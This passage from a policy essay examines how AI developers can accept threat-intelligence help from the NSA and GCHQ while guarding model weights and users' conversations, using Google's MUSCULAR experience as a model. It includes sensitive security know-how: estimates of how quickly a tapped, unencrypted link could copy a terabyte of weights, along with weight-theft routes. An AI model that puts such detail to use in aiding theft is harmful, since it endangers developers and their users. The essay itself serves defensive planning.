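The separation isn't very strong, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the intelligence community among the center's partners in developing and carrying out evaluations. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings. A developer that wants to keep a stripped-down model away from intelligence staff would need to have that written into its agreement.

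### Sharing warnings, and calling the FBI

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed an information sharing and analysis center for AI. Banks and electricity companies already have such centers, through which competitors warn one another about attackers. If one developer noticed someone sending its engineers fake job offers with malware attached, the others could look for the same file that day.

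The government was slow to set up the center. Nick Andersen, an official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), told an industry audience that the administration was committed to sharing information but wanted to "get that relationship right", Cybersecurity Dive reported. CISA is also poorly equipped to help. By June 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon. A developer that prefers to deal with a civilian agency may find that the NSA has more people and better information.

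AI companies already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an information-sharing program. The forum's *The AI Security Landscape* urged governments to strengthen existing partnerships and channels. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides from its workshop that May, distinguished sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body after a particular incident. A company may willingly share the address of a hostile server but be much more reluctant to report that somebody copied its weights.

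If somebody does break in, the FBI is the lead federal agency for investigating it. Justice Department prosecutors can bring criminal charges based on its findings, but the bureau needs evidence from the victim. Neither the June order nor the memorandum requires a developer to call the FBI. In 2010 Google told the bureau about the break-in but wouldn't let an FBI counterintelligence supervisor work at Google's headquarters, and an AI developer could presumably set the same limit today.

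Google depends less on these channels than a smaller developer does. Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that her team, which defends Google, disrupts adversaries by building "the most complete threat picture" (Joyce 2026). Google DeepMind presumably benefits from that work. A company whose only business is AI has to build its own team, hire a security firm or ask the government.

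### Britain

In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre gives companies security guidance and helps them respond to serious attacks. It's part of GCHQ, so a company that asks it for help is dealing with an agency that both defends and spies, like the NSA. Google DeepMind is based in London, so GCHQ is one of its home agencies. GCHQ also helped tap the data-center links of DeepMind's parent company, Google.

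The AI Security Institute is part of the government's science and technology department and is separate from GCHQ. Like CAISI, it tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with developers, and it is better placed to tell a company what its model can do than who is trying to steal it.

The two countries' defensive agencies also work together. The NSA's news page carries a joint statement by the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their leaders wrote that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that they had to act swiftly. A developer that gives information to one of these agencies should therefore ask whether the others will see it.

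### Who found the Chinese campaign of 2025?

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used its model Claude to try to break into about thirty organizations, and had succeeded in a few cases. It believed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic itself detected the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organizations and coordinated with the authorities. It didn't name those authorities or give the date it first contacted them.

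As Google did in 2010, Anthropic found the hackers and then brought in the government. But these hackers were using Anthropic's product to attack others, not breaking into Anthropic itself. Anthropic could see what they typed, so it was better placed than any agency to notice them. If someone tried to steal Claude's weights, however, Anthropic might see only an employee logging in at an odd hour, while an intelligence agency might already have read about the plan in somebody's messages.

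The case is good evidence that a developer can detect a state-linked campaign without a tip. It's much weaker evidence about what agencies give in return, because Anthropic didn't say whether the authorities helped it identify the hackers.

### Which attackers do developers plan for?

The usual reference on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research organization. It describes 38 ways to steal weights and proposes five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The first level is meant to stop amateurs. The fifth is meant to stop top-priority operations by the states with the most capable hacking organizations, which can spend years and enormous sums on one target. RAND thought developers would probably need help from the national security community to reach the fifth level.

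These classes depend on an attacker's skill and resources, not its nationality, so the NSA and GCHQ surely belong in the top class. But a developer that relies on the NSA to reach the fifth level is in practice protecting itself from China or Russia, not from the NSA.

Developers' own frameworks have also been vague about attackers' nationality. In the safety policy that applied in 2025, Anthropic promised to protect certain advanced models from most attackers, including criminal gangs and state hackers who target many organizations, but not from state programs that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's framework used RAND's security levels. Neither company named the NSA, GCHQ or any other home or allied agency as an attacker.

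There are innocent reasons for this. A framework that describes attackers by ability doesn't need a list of countries, and most developers have more reason to fear theft by China than by their own government, which can buy access to their models. A company that hopes to work with the NSA also won't want to call it a threat in public. But an agency that tapped a developer's network might want the users' messages, as the NSA did with Google, and a plan for protecting model weights doesn't necessarily cover those messages.

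The US government's documents are about foreign adversaries. In the June memorandum, Trump also barred national security agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban covers only their use of AI, so it doesn't stop them from collecting an AI company's traffic abroad under Executive Order 12333, which they would consider lawful.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

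The reported terms mainly give the companies more to do. They are to monitor their models during training and use, commission outside assessments, and set up independent board committees to make sure problems are fixed. The terms include no promise of threat intelligence or any other help from an agency.

Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists "unauthorised access to technical systems" among the areas that need safeguards. This could mean intruders gaining access to a company's model weights, or a model hacking into other people's computers. The second reading seems a little more likely because the other areas listed, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, are mostly dangers that a model could create.

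The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced soon afterwards, could matter more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it has 120 days to make recommendations. Its work includes reviewing how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar. If this review, led by an intelligence official, led to mandatory reporting, developers would lose some of their freedom to decide what the government learns about a break-in.

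### Support and pressure on the same company

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows that the government can help a company and punish it at the same time. The administration accused Anthropic of trying to restrict how the government uses its AI, and the dispute went to court.

In the June memorandum, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the government's AI policy. Part of that policy is that no company should be able to stop the government from using an AI system it depends on, or change that system without approval. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* noted that most people saw the order as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

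Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum lists threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason for one. Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA already had such an exception. The officials who wrote the memorandum apparently recognized that ending a company's contracts could also cut off a useful exchange of warnings. But because exceptions expire within a year and agency heads have to report them to the White House, the company has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

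The same document contains the offer to help "willing" companies protect their technology. The offer doesn't exclude a company that has lost its contracts, and none of these accounts reports that an agency withheld a warning from Anthropic. White House officials still met Anthropic in the spring to discuss Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the September accord alongside Trump.

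The Commerce Department has also both helped and restricted AI developers. It runs CAISI, which developers rely on for testing, and in June 2026 it used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, Horizon reported. A developer that shows the department what an unreleased model can do is therefore giving information to officials who could limit where it sells the model.

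## Which parts of Google's experience apply to an AI developer?

An AI developer can apply much of what Google learned, above all that encryption protects a line no matter who is listening. The comparison works less well for model weights, because MUSCULAR collected users' messages, while a government that wants its own country's best model can usually buy it, ask for it or try to force the company to provide it. Most developers would probably do best to accept help from their own country's intelligence agency but protect their systems as if that agency were also an attacker.

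### Agencies know more about attackers

Google noticed the Aurora intruders on its own, but Sergey Brin reportedly needed a classified briefing to learn who officials thought had directed them. AI developers have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that they lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence.

A company can still learn a fair amount without an intelligence agency's help. Mandiant had encountered the Aurora group before, and in 2025 Anthropic concluded from its own evidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers who were misusing Claude. But a private company can't easily get advance warning of an attack from intercepted messages. It's hard to say how useful such warnings would be to AI developers, because there was no confirmed public case of model-weight theft as of December 2025, according to the *International AI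 Safety Report 2026*.

The value of identifying an attacker also depends on what the company can do with that information. Google had to repair its network no matter who had broken in.

### Help with defense is no promise of restraint

As far as the public knows, the NSA never promised Google that it would leave the company's traffic alone. An AI developer shouldn't assume it has such a promise, but it can ask for one, and there is some evidence that the government will accept limits when a company bargains for them.

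In May 2026, US officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract to let the NSA keep using Anthropic's products. They said it would bar the NSA from using the model on Americans' data. It also left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Defense Department had demanded earlier that year. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for contracts with other companies.

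However, this limit covers only the NSA's use of Anthropic's model. It doesn't address whether the NSA may collect Anthropic's traffic abroad, as it did Google's. A developer that also wants protection from such collection has to negotiate for that too.

### The company can't check what the agency holds back

Google learned of MUSCULAR from a newspaper, more than four years after the site opened. An AI developer may be able to see even less, because the agency may be running the developer's own product. DiMolfetta explains that "access" to a model can mean using it through a service the company controls or running it inside a government environment. The company can at least record the requests if it runs the service, but it may see nothing if the government does. Anthropic's lawyer told a court that once Claude is running on government systems, the company can't alter how it works or who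 can use it. The government's lawyer didn't dispute this, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*.

In August 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos model for testing the defenses of US military networks. The agency was also measuring how well Mythos found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If Mythos found a flaw in a router that a Chinese ministry and an American AI developer both use, the NSA could keep the flaw secret for its own operations, and the developer wouldn't know that its router was vulnerable.

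The rules are partly hidden as well. The NSA's test of AI models' hacking ability is classified, and the White House told agencies to share the results with developers only "as appropriate". By October 2026 the administration still hadn't published its framework for access to models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said it was unclear even which models the framework covered.

### Shared information can describe the company's weak points

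No public evidence shows that the NSA tapped Google's links using anything the company had given it, but an agency could use what a company shares to spy on it. That risk is greater for an AI developer that accepts the staff vetting and data-center reviews now available. For example, a spy could choose whom to recruit from the list of employees submitted for vetting.

Somebody could steal this information from the agency, so the developer could be harmed even if the agency never misuses it. RAND lists US intelligence agencies among the organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

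Moving AI work closer to the government could create similar problems. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns about putting AI development beside the less restricted computer systems at government laboratories. The developer and the laboratory would then depend on each other's security, and an intruder looking for commercial AI secrets there could also learn about work related to nuclear weapons.

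### Encryption works against every listener

Google's link encryption didn't depend on knowing who was tapping the line. Agencies other than the NSA also intercept data. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China's methods of acquiring American technology include siphoning off "data in transit around the world". After Chinese hackers broke into American telecommunications companies, US officials recommended encrypted messaging, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*.

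The lesson to encrypt the links between data centers is the most useful of the five because a developer can act on it without first deciding whether to trust the NSA. The same equipment keeps out the NSA, GCHQ and China's Ministry of State Security, but it protects data only while it travels over those links.

### Does a home agency need to steal a model?

An AI developer's closest match to Gmail is its record of what people type into a chatbot. If a foreign official asks the chatbot to draft a negotiating position, an intelligence agency would like to read that conversation. A company that copies the conversation between data centers faces nearly the same problem Google did in 2010.

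Weights are a different prize. The NSA apparently had no interest in Google's business secrets, but it has a direct use for a good model. It also has easier ways to get one than tapping a cable:

- **Buying:** The Pentagon said in spring 2026 that seven AI companies had agreed to deploy their models on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*.
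- **Asking:** Developers can give the government early access to a model under the June executive order. TechTarget questioned whether this would be voluntary in practice for companies that want government contracts.
- **Compelling:** In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its technology, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

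An agency might still want a copy of a model that nobody could take away. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed export limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The administration later lifted the limits. A company can also refuse certain uses, as Anthropic did with mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. A thief could remove some of a model's built-in safeguards, since these are often in the weights (*AI Security Priorities*, 2026).

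These motives seem weaker than the NSA's reasons for collecting mail. A stolen model would come without updates or technical support, and if the theft became public, other companies might stop cooperating. The Anthropic dispute suggests that a developer has more reason to worry about its government pressuring it openly than about its government secretly stealing its model.

### Allied agencies and foreign data centers

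An allied government usually has less power over an American company than the US government does, so it has fewer ways to get what it wants without stealing it. A promise from the NSA wouldn't bind it either. Britain's GCHQ, which kept the buffer of copied traffic at the MUSCULAR site, could collect an American developer's traffic even if the NSA had agreed not to.

Britain has a legitimate route to some models. The NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Other allies may not have such an arrangement, and in October it was still unclear whether the US framework allowed developers to share models with foreign governments.

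A country that depends on foreign AI has a reason to want its own copy of the model it uses. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that such countries have a fallback they can run under national control, in case the country that makes the model cuts off access. The fallback would be a model whose weights anyone can download, not a stolen one, and the paper notes that having the weights isn't enough by itself. But an ally worried about losing access would also value stolen weights more than the NSA would, since the NSA can usually buy what it wants.

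If the developer puts a copy of the model in a foreign data center, the host government may also gain access to the machines. It could seize the equipment or order the operator to let government technicians in. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping its best model in its own country and letting foreign users connect to it over an encrypted link. Answers would take slightly longer to arrive, and some foreign customers might insist on a local copy so that their data stays in their country.

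### Copying a model in 13 minutes

Suppose a developer has a model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, and stores each one in a single byte. The whole model is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits, or 10 billion bits, per second can move it in

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds,

which is a little over 13 minutes. If the link is unencrypted, anyone tapping it during those 13 minutes gets the model.

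An agency that reads mail has to keep listening for new messages, but one that wants a model needs only a single complete copy. It will probably have more than one chance to get one, since developers have to place copies wherever they serve users. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that a model in use can run in many different places and stays unchanged through millions of requests.

The MUSCULAR site had the capacity for this. After the 2010 upgrade it could take in 20 gigabits per second, so it could have captured a terabyte in under seven minutes, and its buffer would have held the file for days. Sending the file to Fort Meade would have been harder, because the site was allocated only 60 gigabytes a day for that and a terabyte would have used almost 17 days' allocation. The filters would also have needed changing, because a file of weights wouldn't contain a target's address.

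One big advantage of a tap over breaking into a server is that it copies data the developer is already sending, so nothing looks unusual. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes an intruder who has reached unencrypted weights on a server but still has to send a large amount of data out of the data center, which the developer might notice or limit.

An eavesdropper stealing a model has to capture nearly all of it, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole. With e-mails, a few missing messages hardly matter. If the developer spreads the transfer over several cables, a tap on one of them might be useless. But this defense is fragile, because an agency with access to one carrier's cables may have access to the others.

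An AI developer needs to encrypt every transfer of its model's weights, because one unencrypted copy out of a hundred may be enough for someone to steal the whole model. Google, by contrast, could have protected 99 percent of its mail traffic by encrypting 99 percent of it. The developer's systems should therefore block any transfer of weights if the encryption fails.

### What link encryption leaves exposed

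Eavesdropping is only one of the 38 ways to steal weights on RAND's list. Several of the others work no matter how well a developer encrypts its links.

A model's weights are normally readable on the machine that runs it. Developers often run models on rented chips in shared data centers, as *CloakLM* points out, so another company may control the building and some of the equipment. One possible defense is special hardware that protects the weights on the machine itself. *AI Security Priorities* says this "could" greatly reduce the opportunities for attack, but it's still a research goal, and developers can't rely on it yet.

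Developers also make extra copies of model weights. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, researchers sometimes keep weights on their own laptops, although the speaker expected this to become less common. An attacker could steal such a copy without getting into the data center.

Link encryption can't stop employees from leaking what they know. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee and accused him of hiding a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room (Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*). A court hasn't decided whether he did it, and officials haven't said that a government was involved. Such a device would pick up speech in the room, which link encryption doesn't protect. Some of a developer's most valuable knowledge is about how to train a model, and an employee can give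 this away in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026).

Finally, an attacker may use access that the company itself granted, which RAND lists as "organizationally approved access." A developer that gives an agency the weights of an unreleased model for testing can no longer rely on encryption to protect that copy.

### Relying on the state

Some writers want the government to take much more responsibility for protecting AI companies. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of leading developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument that these companies should be "treated like strategic national assets". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *Lock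 Down the Labs*, part of Situational Awareness, that developers were on course to hand their most important secrets to China's government.

They have a good case. The most capable attackers are states, and few companies can match a state's money, patience or knowledge of other spies. A company also suffers only part of the harm from a theft. If China copies an American model, the company loses sales, but the country may lose a technological lead that took years to build. A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little on security.

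The drawback is that the developer becomes dependent on a government that may turn against it. After Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in August 2026 (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). She found that the government wanted to punish Anthropic for its criticism and pointed out that days earlier the defense secretary had proposed forcing the same company to cooperate, according to MeriTalk.

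The government won the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The judges held that the law didn't require a hostile motive and it was enough for Claude to pose a risk (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)). Seventeen former national security officials told the court that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. In November the administration was urging the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

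MUSCULAR is the best objection to this policy, because an agency that helps a company against China may still exploit the company's weaknesses. People who favor a bigger role for the state could reply that theft by China would do far more harm than American spying on foreign users. That may be true for weights, but it won't reassure a developer's foreign customers.

### Treating the home agency as an attacker

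A developer could instead design its defenses to keep out the NSA as well as the Chinese and Russian services. Eric Grosse's remark about an arms race with government agencies came close to this view. RAND's ranking of attackers is also compatible with it. One of RAND's examples of what the most capable states can do is the 231 cyber operations that American spy agencies carried out in 2011.

This policy is attractive because engineers can test whether an outsider can read a link. The developer doesn't have to guess whether the NSA's director is sincere, or what an agency intends now or will intend under the next president.

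But a developer that also refuses to deal with the agency loses warnings only a government can provide. It would have to pay for more of its own security and might lose government business. The strongest objection is that the developer can't treat its own government like a foreign one. The NSA may be one attacker among several on a cable in Britain, but in the United States the government can go to court, cancel contracts or restrict exports, and encryption doesn't prevent any of these. The policy is therefore much more useful as advice to engineers than to the people who run the company.

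### Accepting help without relying on good faith

The third policy is to take the agency's help but make sure the company's security doesn't depend on the agency behaving well. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* comes fairly close to this position, arguing that government involvement is probably necessary but "carries its own risks". Google had in effect adopted this policy by 2022, when it was working with the NSA again and encrypting the links that the agency had once tapped.

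The case for adopting both policies is that they solve different problems. An agency can tell a developer who is trying to attack it, and encryption protects the developer's data if the agency is also intercepting its traffic. Google didn't have to choose between them.

Cooperating cautiously with the agency takes more work than trusting it. Lawyers have to negotiate each exchange, engineers have to remove sensitive details before sharing anything, and both take time during an attack. The agency may also share less with a company that is visibly guarded.

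No company will fully reach the ideal of never depending on the agency's good faith. Some help works only if the agency sees the company's weak points, and a developer that acts on a tip it can't check is relying on the agency's honesty. The ideal is still useful because it prompts the developer to ask, before each exchange, how much damage the agency could do with the information if it wanted to.

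I think this is the best of the three policies for a developer that has to worry about foreign spies, as all the leading ones now do.

### Terms for cooperation

This table suggests what a developer could share for each kind of help, and what it should remove first.

| Help from the agency | What to share | What to strip out or keep |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about attackers | Hostile addresses, malicious files and the times of attacks | Users' names and messages; internal data formats |
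| Investigation of a break-in | Malware and records from the affected machines | Source code, weights and diagrams of the rest of the network |
| Model testing | Use of the model through the developer's own service, with safeguards off if the test requires it | The weights |
| Review of a data center | The design of one site, shown to named reviewers on the premises | Encryption keys, cable routes and plans of other sites |
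| Staff vetting | Names of people in the few most sensitive jobs, with their consent | Details of which systems each person can reach |

The first row resembles what the Post's sources said Google would share in 2010. The help in the last two rows requires the most trust, so a developer might reasonably buy it from a private firm unless the developer expects an attack by a major state.

A written agreement should limit the agency to using the information for defense. It should bar the agency from passing the information to staff who collect intelligence or to allied agencies, and require it to report any flaw it finds in the developer's systems by a fixed date. The developer needs these terms in its own contract because the White House wrote that the June executive order creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. A contract won't reveal a secret violation, so the developer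 should still remove the most sensitive details from what it shares.

The developer should also be free to tell its customers that the agreement exists and what kinds of information it covers. Google's users never got an official answer about the 2010 agreement. The first testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the Commerce Department didn't provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

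The developer should hold the encryption keys rather than leave them with the agency, the carrier or the owner of a rented data center. No single employee should be able to export a key or a full set of weights. The developer could follow the example of the NSA, which, after Snowden took its documents, required two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored its staff for unusual behavior, as AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes.

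Logs are just as important. If an agency tests a model through the developer's service, the developer can record every request and keep the record where the employees who deal with the agency can't change it. If the agency objects that its questions are classified, the two sides could agree that an inspector general will keep the full log, while the developer records at least when the agency used the model and how much data it received. This arrangement is weaker because the developer would again be trusting part of the government.

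The agency can help test the developer's defenses, but it shouldn't be the only tester, since it may prefer not to disclose a weakness it finds. The developer could hire a private firm to simulate a spy agency that has a carrier's help. The developer would send a terabyte of random numbers, disguised as a new model, between two data centers while the firm copied the traffic on one of the developer's lines. If the firm could recover the file, so could the NSA, GCHQ or anyone else with access to the cable.
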